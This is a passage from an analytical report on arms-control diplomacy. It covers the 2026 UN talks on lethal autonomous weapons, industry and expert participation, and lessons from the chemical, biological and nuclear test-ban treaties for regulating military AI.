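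That last point could matter a good deal to someone drafting a rule. An army might test a drone's target recognition in March and update the software in June, after the enemy starts to disguise its vehicles. A rule requiring testing "before deployment" would let the army rely on the March results. An engineer would want the rule to cover updates too.

Open meetings give diplomats access to specialists, but the specialists most willing to attend years of UN meetings are often campaigners. ICRAC, for example, opposes autonomous weapons, so governments that want to build them have a reason to discount its advice. Arkin might have given those governments a different assessment.

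### The expert group's report of September 2026

The expert group adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026, completing its three-year mandate. The report contains elements of a possible agreement, including a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), calls the report a "significant diplomatic breakthrough" but finds the description only partly successful.

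The report describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator's intervention. Since 2012, the Pentagon's definition has also centered on selecting and engaging targets without intervention. The phrase "operating together" is new, and replaces a requirement in earlier drafts that the components be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon needed them to operate. On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the system, because the battery can fire without it.

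The new wording may cover much more. In a modern network, one sensor might spot a vehicle, a second might confirm what it is, and the closest launcher might fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari points out that a sensor could fall under the description simply because it could contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to include it in the legal reviews that the laws of war require for new weapons.

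The chair told delegates that the two versions meant the same thing and that the new one avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Engineers could have listed the systems each version covered, and perhaps some did. But the chair seems to have chosen the looser wording because it made agreement easier, so the ambiguity does not show that the drafters lacked expertise.

The United States and Russia also removed several safeguards from the draft in the last days of the session, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Washington Post. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. The deleted passages required that:

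- systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- users take ethical considerations into account;
- people verify targets that AI has identified before an attack.

The first requirement addresses ICRAC's main technical concern, but it may not have come from ICRAC, since many states had also called for a ban on unpredictable systems. The requirement was in a negotiated draft until two governments removed it.

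Neither government explained the deletions to the Post. One technical objection to the word "predictable" is that nobody can foresee everything a machine-learning system will do, so a strict reading might ban all such systems. If this was the American worry, engineers might have helped by proposing a measurable standard, such as a maximum error rate in stated conditions. The objection does not apply to the requirement for human checks, which is easy to understand and feasible for an army to carry out.

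Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but was good enough to start negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil had already spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's rolling text, and a year later more than 70 supported this, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

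### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties began meeting in Geneva on November 16 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Seven states proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. The table shows where governments stood.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which made the proposal |
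| Write a "hybrid" document with binding and non-binding parts | France |
| Write an "international instrument", without specifying a binding protocol | Germany |
| Discuss voluntary guidelines for five more years | United States |
| Do not negotiate, because existing law already covers these weapons | Russia |
| Oppose binding rules | Israel, and according to two EU diplomats also Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey |

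Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. If all of them are parties to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members. Human Rights Watch's 2025 figure of more than 120 supporters covers countries worldwide. The EU diplomats' account comes from Politico, as summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

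Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
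4. During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft said only that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

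Under the final decision, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided, called this a "significant step forward". A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* took some comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complains in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states have settled for talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

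### Would more expertise have changed the result?

Engineers could have done little to resolve the disputes in November. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The words Russia rejected, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", concern legal commitments and have no technical content. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier, so the American government had practical reasons to avoid commitments that would limit its choices.

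Some arguments for a treaty are not technical either. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Someone who agrees would want to ban even weapons that worked perfectly. And evidence that the weapons are unreliable might not persuade a government that expects to improve them before its rivals do.

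A government's willingness to listen to outsiders is a poor guide to what treaty rules it will accept. Before the conference, Russia renewed its demand that observers speak last, and wanted to stop them speaking altogether if any party complained that a speaker was being political. According to Løvold, Russia was mainly targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and often uses its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The United States objected to Russia's conditions, and Britain said they implied observers had "nothing to add", but both governments then resisted binding rules.

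The September session provides a better argument for expertise. According to the Post, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and spent about 15 hours pushing through changes that left the smaller teams "dizzied". A small delegation with its own specialist might have noticed sooner what it was losing with each deletion. But under the consensus rule, it could have saved the deleted passages only by threatening to block the whole report, which treaty supporters needed for the November conference. They may have understood the losses and accepted them.

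The talks were also closed when it mattered most. In September, delegates made the changes in a closed session with the cameras off. The final drafting in November was also closed, and Russia kept observers out. Outsiders had many years to explain their concerns but could not respond when governments changed the text. This makes the CCW a weaker test of open participation than its long list of attendees suggests. Years of access to the earlier discussions did not produce a treaty, but the CCW does not show what would have happened if experts had been present for the final drafting.

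### The General Assembly opens the subject to everyone

The General Assembly offered outsiders a meeting that no single state could block. In December 2024, it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Officials from 96 countries attended the two-day meeting in New York in May 2025, along with the Red Cross, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. At least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW.

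The wider attendance changed what delegates discussed. Algeria argued that autonomous weapons threaten the right to life, and Austria, Costa Rica and others asked whom a court could hold responsible for an unlawful attack. An operator may not be able to predict what the weapon will do, and victims would struggle to sue its programmers. The consultations gave these subjects more time than the CCW had, but they had no mandate to write rules.

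A state could vote for the consultations, as 166 did, without supporting a treaty or accepting any limit on its weapons. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported another General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A few weeks later, the campaign counted only 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

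The June 2026 exchanges on military AI went further by including industry. Over three days and 13 sessions, governments, academics and campaigners discussed the technology from design to battlefield use. Experts described systems such as Maven, which American forces had used earlier that year to help find targets in Iran. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia firmly opposed any binding measure and that participants agreed on little except the value of further talks.

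The United States, which had voted against holding the exchanges, did not attend, according to Klare. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta report in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part either. Microsoft, which was on the list of speakers, was an exception.

The companies have not explained why they stayed away. They may have seen little to gain from a meeting that could not decide anything and where campaigners were likely to criticise them. Their absence mattered because armed forces now buy or rent much of their AI from commercial suppliers. According to NV's summary of the Post's reporting, American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Diplomats at the meeting would have had few people to ask what a supplier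 can see of such use, or whether it can switch the system off.

The governments that did attend also paid little attention to companies. Joris and colleagues, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, complain that delegates concentrated on what states must do under the laws of war and said little about how governments should regulate their suppliers, for example by putting human rights conditions in contracts. Delegates spent a single hour on existing and proposed rules of all kinds. Campaigners discussed the big technology companies at greater length, but at a side event.

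### REAIM brings in the companies

Companies have been more active at the REAIM summits. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation worked on the guidelines, according to UNIDIR (2026). The organisers also held a closed meeting with industry representatives, where participants could later repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They discussed how customers might misuse the systems and where testing falls short.

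Companies know things about these subjects that diplomats don't. They may also speak more frankly when their competitors, customers and critics cannot quote them. But UNIDIR promises contributors that collaboration does not imply endorsement or create binding commitments, so a company can help write the guidelines and then ignore them. The guidelines are evidence that some firms will contribute expertise, but not yet that the industry supports them.

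Governments were less supportive than at earlier summits. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit endorsed its declaration. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, but not the United States or China. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, and both the United States and China had supported the one from The Hague in 2023.

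The summits stayed open to companies and researchers throughout, so openness probably does not explain the decline. The American government changed between the second and third summits, and the new administration was more hostile to international rules on AI. The A Coruña text may also have included stronger commitments. This suggests that a voluntary process can attract major powers that are already willing, but can do little to keep them if they change their minds.

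South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, joined the Netherlands in sponsoring the UN resolution on the June exchanges, and endorsed the declaration in A Coruña. Yet in November, according to the EU diplomats, it resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. A government can sincerely support wide discussion and voluntary principles while wanting to avoid a treaty, especially if it has a heavily armed neighbour.

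### Are defence officials the missing group?

Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, called in Small Wars Journal for defence officials to join the talks. Ong was giving a personal view and wrote before the June exchanges. Ong also thinks practical cooperation on testing and evaluation would depend on these officials. For example, a foreign ministry can promise that operators will check every target, but an officer who runs such a system knows whether the operators have time.

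This would fill a gap that inviting more technology companies would not, but it might not produce stricter rules. The American team in September 2026 included Pentagon representatives, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch described its lawyers as "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy". Defence officials know which restrictions would get in their way and can use that knowledge to remove them. The restrictions they do accept are more likely to work in practice.

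Ong would probably not see this as a failure. She points out that UN disarmament talks traditionally aim to restrict weapons, which puts off defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly. She suggests that defence conferences may be a better place for like-minded countries to start with small, practical projects. Campaigners could reasonably object that such projects would let the governments least inclined to prohibit weapons decide the main question, which is what weapons to prohibit.

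### What the campaigners gained

Open participation has most clearly increased the number of governments that want rules. Most countries have no autonomous weapons programme to protect and few specialists to follow the subject, and campaigners gave them research, arguments and a common vocabulary. Campaigners also found influential allies in the UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross, who all called for binding rules before the November conference. In September, six governments, the Red Cross and the UN human rights office co-sponsored a forum in New York with the Future of Life Institute, where ministers called for negotiations to begin, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

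The campaign's influence is hard to separate from that of events. Drones have killed large numbers of civilians in Ukraine and Sudan, and governments might have become more worried even without campaigners at the talks. But the states that proposed a protocol in November asked for much the same thing as the campaign, and at least the phrase "meaningful human control" can be traced from a small British organisation to the Red Cross's official statements.

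The campaign has had no comparable success with the governments that matter most for the weapons. Its supporters can now wait for the expert group to finish in 2028 or try to negotiate elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The majority could then write the prohibitions it wanted and let experts stay during the drafting, but the United States, Russia and Israel would be free to ignore the result.

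## What do the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests show?

Older negotiations are more useful than the talks on autonomous weapons for judging what companies' support is worth, because few companies took part in those talks. Chemical manufacturers helped to design the inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Drug and biotechnology companies opposed part of a plan for biological weapons inspections, and the plan collapsed in 2001. In the talks on nuclear tests, government-appointed scientists provided the outside help, and companies hardly mattered. Industry support and scientific advice can therefore be examined separately.

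### How chemical companies came to support inspections

A ban on chemical weapons is hard to check without going into private factories. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants in the early 1990s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress.

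After the First World War, some American chemical companies lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which outlawed the use of chemical weapons. The industry learned from public anger about napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War that military work could ruin its reputation. In 1978, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of US production capacity, began to support a treaty banning chemical weapons. The companies no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also preferred to help shape the rules rather than have governments impose ones they could not accept.

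Their support did not produce a quick agreement. Governments had started work on the treaty in the early 1970s and finished in September 1992, 14 years after the American industry came to support it. By then the Cold War had ended and Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran, which made governments much keener to conclude the talks.

Manufacturers in other countries took longer to agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that they had been divided over inspections and the secrecy of industrial processes. In September 1989, Australia called a conference in Canberra to break the impasse. About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended, along with representatives of companies that made roughly 95 percent of the world's chemicals. Industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia promised to work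 with governments towards a global ban.

The conference also led to an industry forum that met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. While the talks were still going on, Greco (1991) called these meetings "highly useful" in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*. The companies had no vote, and the treaty remained an agreement between governments.

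Governments meanwhile tried out the inspections. Yugoslavia and West Germany reported on trials, according to a 1990 document list of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that hosted the talks. East Germany staged a surprise-style "challenge" inspection at a chemical plant and described it in its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990). Greco thought such trials provided a great deal of information for improving the draft. The American manufacturers ran their own tests of the inspection and record-keeping rules.

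### Protecting trade secrets

Companies mainly worried that foreign inspectors would steal their secrets. At a US Senate hearing in 1997, Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical in Houston agreed that a visitor could learn a valuable process just by seeing how the company arranged its equipment or what temperatures it used. The treaty deals with this through what negotiators call managed access. Inspectors need enough evidence to establish that a plant is not making weapons, but they do not need to see the whole plant.

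Companies can cover sensitive equipment, and a government can negotiate an agreement on where inspectors may go in a particular plant. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told the hearing that officials would ask a company like Johnson's which parts of its plant and which procedures it wanted to keep from view, and write an agreement that excluded them. At plants that make common industrial chemicals, inspectors must give 120 hours' notice and can stay for only 24 hours. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that industrial spies had so many other methods that inspections might add only slightly to the danger.

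The industry also asked for wider inspections than the draft treaty proposed. The draft concentrated on plants making certain dual-use chemicals, most of which were in Western countries. In June 1991, the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have spread the burden over more countries and made it riskier to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. The negotiators widened the inspections considerably, but not as far as the industry proposed. The US government had liked the idea at first, then realised that it would expose sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule to protect their young chemical industries.

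It is hard to tell how much of the treaty's technical quality came from companies. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led the American association's work on the treaty, said that industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would be technically sound. But Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* credits Mathews, a scientific adviser on Australia's team, with drafting the crucial technical annexes and widening the inspections of industry. Governments evidently had good chemists available. Companies could add practical knowledge of their own plants and a credible promise to let inspectors in.

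### Industry support in the US Senate

That promise was valuable when the treaty reached the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that it would overload American businesses with paperwork and let foreign competitors spy on them. Frederick Webber, the association's president, replied that his members had helped write the inspection rules and had put them through "live fire tests over and over again" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). He submitted a letter of support from the association's board, which included executives from Dow, DuPont and Exxon Chemical.

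Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and a fierce opponent of the treaty, had opened the hearing by objecting that the association represented just 191 companies, while at least 3,000 businesses would be affected. He said that large companies could afford to comply with the new rules but small ones could not. Joe Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that about 2,000 companies would have duties under the treaty, and that 90 percent of them would only have to fill in a short form. Webber pointed out that a third of the association's members had annual sales below $100 million. Helms had still identified a real problem with consulting an industry through its trade association, because the firms that attend the meetings may not represent the rest.

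The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Eight more opponents would have defeated it, so industry support may have been decisive, although nobody can say how many senators it persuaded. That support at least gave the treaty's backers an answer to the complaint that it would harm business. One of them told the Senate it was surprising to hear "nonindustry people shouting industry concern", according to the Congressional Record. The companies also had a commercial reason to want approval, because the treaty restricts chemical trade with countries that have not joined it.

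Industry support did not settle the arguments about national security. The chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted the original terms of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But when the Senate approved the treaty, it barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis, and Congress later tried to let the president refuse challenge inspections. Amy Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that other countries would copy these exemptions.

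### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added one. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories each year. International teams could have investigated suspected violations, and could also have visited declared sites without any accusation of a violation.

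American drug companies accepted much of this. Their trade association, PhRMA, set out its position in August 2000 in a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists, a group that favoured strong inspections. As Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues explain in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, both organisations supported the declarations and the investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about the other visits, which the scientists considered essential. The companies thought these visits were not worth the risk to confidential information and to the sites' reputations, since neighbours or customers might assume that a factory visited by weapons inspectors had done something wrong.

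Biotechnology companies had particular reason to fear inspections, because a single strain of bacteria can represent a large share of a company's investment and is easy to carry away. A badly organised visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in 1994, under a separate arrangement, had added to the industry's distrust.

On July 25, 2001, the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes, and the talks collapsed. A US government review had found 37 problems with the text, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Mahley argued that inspections could expose American trade secrets while having "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at suspicious sites abroad. He also thought the draft gave too little protection to US biodefence programmes and would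 still have let a country hide a weapons programme in places it did not have to declare.

### Did the drug companies sink it?

A reporter asked Mahley that day whether lobbying by drug and biotechnology companies had decided the matter. Mahley called that "incorrect" and said the cost to the industry was only one component of the decision, according to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He was unlikely to say otherwise, but he also pointed out that Washington had maintained since 1991, four years before the protocol negotiations began, that nobody could verify the biological convention.

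Other evidence also suggests the industry's role was limited. The United States was the only country at the final session that did not support the draft protocol, although several European countries had large drug industries with secrets of their own. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy in Bill Clinton's White House, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. PhRMA had published its objections while Clinton was still president, so if Harris was right, the change of government mattered more than the companies did. Colin Powell, George W. Bush's secretary of state, however, thought Clinton's team would probably have rejected the draft too. Mahley, who represented both administrations at the talks, said he had made the same points under each.

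The companies probably did some damage indirectly. They wanted American law to let the manager of each site, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see. A manager could use that power to hide a weapon as well as to protect a valuable strain. Every safeguard for honest companies therefore made it easier to argue that inspections would not catch cheats, which was the US government's main complaint.

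PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization had both supported approval of the chemical weapons treaty, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Negotiators had copied the draft's rules on managed access almost word for word from that treaty, which American chemical companies had helped to write. So the drug industry was consulted, agreed to most of the plan and opposed one important part of it.

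The two sides seem to have run too few trial visits together. In 1999, a bill in Congress called for trial visits to companies during and after the negotiations. Yet in 2004, three years after the talks had collapsed, CSIS, a Washington think tank, was still bringing together senior industry scientists to plan them. Chemical companies, by contrast, knew from experience what an inspection would involve when they endorsed the chemical weapons treaty. Earlier trials might have reassured the drug companies, or confirmed that visits were as risky and uninformative as critics said. They would not have removed the government's worries about its own biodefence laboratories.

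### Scientists and the nuclear test ban

Governments brought in scientists at the start of the talks on ending nuclear tests. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret explosion. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, they generally agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would readily reveal tests in the atmosphere, and that sound travelling through water would reveal tests in the ocean. A deep underground test was harder to detect because, if no debris escaped, the only evidence would be seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

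Seismologists can locate the source of these waves by comparing their arrival times at several stations. When the signal is weak, it is difficult to tell whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake. Partly because governments doubted that seismic monitoring would work well enough, they left underground explosions out of the limited test ban they agreed in 1963. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, seismologists could already monitor underground tests as well as governments had wanted in 1963. This largely removed the main technical objection to a complete ban, but governments did not adopt one until nearly thirty years later.

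To keep the technical work moving, Sweden submitted papers in March 1976 on how countries could monitor a test ban together, and on July 22 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts, as Console recounts. Governments appointed its members, and no company had a seat. The group studied how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, including by exchanging data from their stations. It met for about two weeks at a time and held its 32nd session in August 1991, chaired by Ola Dahlman of Sweden, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). It also ran international trials of its proposed network.

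Governments began negotiating a comprehensive test ban treaty in January 1994, and under their mandate they had to take the scientists' work into account, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). When the negotiations began, the scientists had been preparing for more than 17 years.

The treaty relies on technologies that measure seismic waves, radioactivity, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the oceans. The unequal progress of these four technologies gives some idea of what the group achieved. Ringdal (1996) described seismic monitoring as the most advanced and gave the group much of the credit. Ringdal was not neutral, since he had been the group's scientific secretary for its entire existence, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute he directed. Seismology also had a head start, because scientists study earthquakes for other reasons.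 But it is reasonable to think that the group's twenty years of joint work saved the negotiators time.

The UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty in September 1996. It has never taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and send their data to an international centre. The scientists gave governments a working monitoring system, but that was not enough to bring a binding ban into force.

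### The three cases side by side

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part besides diplomats | Chemical companies and government scientists | Drug and biotechnology companies, and government specialists | Scientists whom governments appointed |
| When | US companies from 1978; a global industry forum after 1989 | During the talks of 1995–2001 | In 1958, and from 1976 to 1996 |
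| What happened | A treaty in force, with inspections of private plants | No protocol | A monitoring system, but no treaty in force |
| What else differed | The Cold War had ended; companies no longer made the weapons | The US government doubted that inspections could work and wanted to protect its biodefence programmes | Explosions send signals across borders, so monitors rarely need access to private property |

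The chemical case is good evidence that companies can improve a treaty and help it through a national legislature. The biological case shows that consulting companies may bring out an objection that negotiators cannot remove without weakening the agreement. It does not show the effects of excluding companies, because the negotiators did not exclude them. The nuclear case supports the argument that governments can get excellent technical advice without admitting companies, at least where companies do not control what the inspectors need to measure.

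### What can the chemical weapons inspectorate ask of AI companies?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical treaty's inspections, has begun to deal with AI. It worries that AI tools for planning chemical reactions could help people design poisons faster and with less training. In April 2024, its director-general met ten outside experts. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with extreme risks from AI.

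The organisation then set up a working group of 15 people from universities, the technology and chemical industries, and its own scientific board. The group spent 2025 on the subject, heard from 13 invited experts and held one of its meetings in Shanghai. The EU and the United States helped pay for its work. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recommends partnerships with AI developers, many of whom may know little about the chemical treaty. It also recommends that the organisation keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anybody can use without verification. The report says the organisation should also hire its own data scientists and software engineers.

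These recommendations depend on goodwill. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the organisation cannot require an AI company to hand over its safety evaluations or to coordinate with it before releasing a model. Sofi notes that Anthropic has advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI has reportedly advertised a similar job. These specialists may do much the same work as international inspectors, but they answer to their employers.

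The working group proposes that governments have a list of warning signs that somebody is misusing AI, such as unusual patterns of questions on a platform for planning chemical synthesis. A chemist at the OPCW could help decide which patterns are suspicious. But the company running the platform has the records, and a national authority will normally learn about the questions only if the company reports them or the law lets officials demand them.

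The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no independent power over chemical companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, which then pass laws requiring their companies to report production and admit inspectors. States have not yet agreed on a similar duty to disclose dangerous AI capabilities, but they could do so and write it into national law. The convention already covers any poison made as a weapon, including one that an AI system designed, but it does not require anyone to declare the AI system.

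### Where AI resembles these cases

AI is most like the chemical case in its commercial structure. Private companies own a technology with many harmless uses and want to protect their secrets from competitors, but they also have a reason to want rules that apply to everyone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told an interviewer that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Sofi reports. The chemical companies' proposal to inspect plants worldwide followed a similar logic.

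But chemical companies had stopped making weapons before they supported the ban, whereas AI companies sell their models to armed forces and would lose business if governments restricted military use. Chemical inspectors can also test samples for a list of substances, while inspectors examining an AI model might find that the same abilities help both a pharmacist and a poisoner. And governments had already decided to get rid of chemical weapons, but the strongest military powers want more AI.

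On secrets, AI may be closer to the biological case. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets most of what the company spent years developing, as does a thief who takes a valuable bacterial strain. AI companies might therefore accept declarations and investigations of serious incidents but resist routine inspections, as the drug companies did. Governments also have secret AI programmes to protect, and could use the companies' objections as a convenient extra reason to refuse inspections.

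AI differs most from nuclear testing in what outsiders can observe. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion whether or not the government responsible cooperates. A data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but this does not reveal what it is computing. Seismologists also had decades to improve their methods while the physics of earthquakes stayed the same, whereas AI developers change their methods every few months.

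Governments could still copy the timing of the Group of Scientific Experts by appointing engineers now to test ways of monitoring large AI training runs, without first agreeing on any limits. Ansari estimates that the necessary hardware will take years to develop and deploy, which is a good reason to start early. The engineers would need access to working data centres for realistic trials, so they would have to involve companies much sooner than the seismologists did.

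## Does wider participation slow negotiations down?

The seismologists who prepared the way for a nuclear test ban did not delay the diplomats, because they did most of their work before the treaty talks began. Defenders of small, closed negotiations worry about the bargaining itself, when every extra participant can take up time, publicise a concession or raise a new demand.

But in a consensus forum, adding states affects the length of talks very differently from adding companies, universities or campaign groups, because only states bring a veto.

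### More states with a veto

If every state must accept a text, and each has a 99 percent chance of accepting it whatever the others do, the chance that all *n* states accept is 0.99^*n*. That is 97 percent for three states but 28 percent for the CCW's 128 parties. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed chance.

| Number of states | Each accepts with probability 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
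|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the 1963 test-ban talks) | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 25 (the last two UN expert groups on cyber security) | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 128 (the CCW) | 0.1% | 28% | 88% |
| 193 (the whole UN) | 0.005% | 14% | 82% |

For 128 states to have the same chance of agreement as three, each could reject only about one text in 4,200.

Real governments do not decide independently, since many follow their allies or regional group. If the 128 states acted as ten blocs, the chance of agreement would rise from 28 to 90 percent. Diplomats also rewrite a text until the objections stop, which helps explain how working groups open to every UN member reached consensus on cyber security in 2021 and 2025. The calculation therefore exaggerates how much a larger number of participants by itself hinders agreement, although a text that 193 governments can accept may require little of them.

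One determined objector matters far more than the number of participants. Unanimous acceptance can never be more likely than acceptance by the least willing state, so if that state has decided to refuse, talks will fail whether they have three participants or 128. In 2026, the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus. As a result, Just Security reports, the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

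A large forum is more likely to include an unwilling state. A small forum avoids this problem only if it excludes that state, and in talks on military AI the least willing states include some with the most advanced weapons.

Research on the EU also suggests that the voting rule matters at least as much as the number of members. *Time is of the essence*, an article on EU lawmaking, cites one study that found that admitting new members slowed decisions, and a later study that questioned this. It also cites several studies that found that majority voting among governments speeds decisions up.

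### More speakers without a vote

A five-day UN session has about 1,800 minutes of meeting time, at six hours a day. If all 92 organisations that applied to the Global Mechanism in 2026 (on the higher count) had spoken for three minutes each, they would have used 276 minutes, or 15 percent of the session. The 42 that no state blocked would have used 126 minutes, or 7 percent, so on these assumptions blocking the other 50 saved two and a half hours. Three minutes for each of the 193 member states would take 579 minutes, almost a third of the session.

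The terms of access can change these figures greatly. If all 92 organisations spoke for three minutes on each of the Mechanism's five main subjects, they would use 23 of the week's 30 meeting hours, leaving states only seven. A chair can prevent this by fixing the total time for outsiders instead. In a single three-hour session, each of the 92 would get just under two minutes, and outsiders would use a tenth of the week's meeting time however many of them came.

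Two minutes is little time to explain why a definition is wrong. In *Constitutions of international organisations*, Polat compares the rules of more than 110 organisations and points out that limiting discussion speeds up decisions but can make them worse, because delegates have less opportunity to exchange and challenge information. Written submissions would take up no meeting time, but people would still have to read them.

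### Why an audience can make bargaining harder

Observers can also slow a negotiation without saying anything. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) models a negotiation in which people at home cannot be sure whether their delegate shares their aims. If they can watch the bargaining, the delegate can show loyalty by taking a hard line, even when the delegate knows a compromise would be better for the country. If they see only the final agreement, the delegate gains less from posturing. But closed doors also make it easier for a delegate who does not share the public's aims to give too much away.

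Suppose a delegate could accept a limit on autonomous weapons in exchange for inspections of a rival's factories. She thinks the deal is good, but her defence ministry suspects her of being soft. In private talks, she can secure the inspections before she has to defend the concession at home. If the talks are public, the ministry sees her offer the concession before she has secured anything in return, so she may hold back. If her counterpart does the same, the talks fail even though both would have liked the deal.

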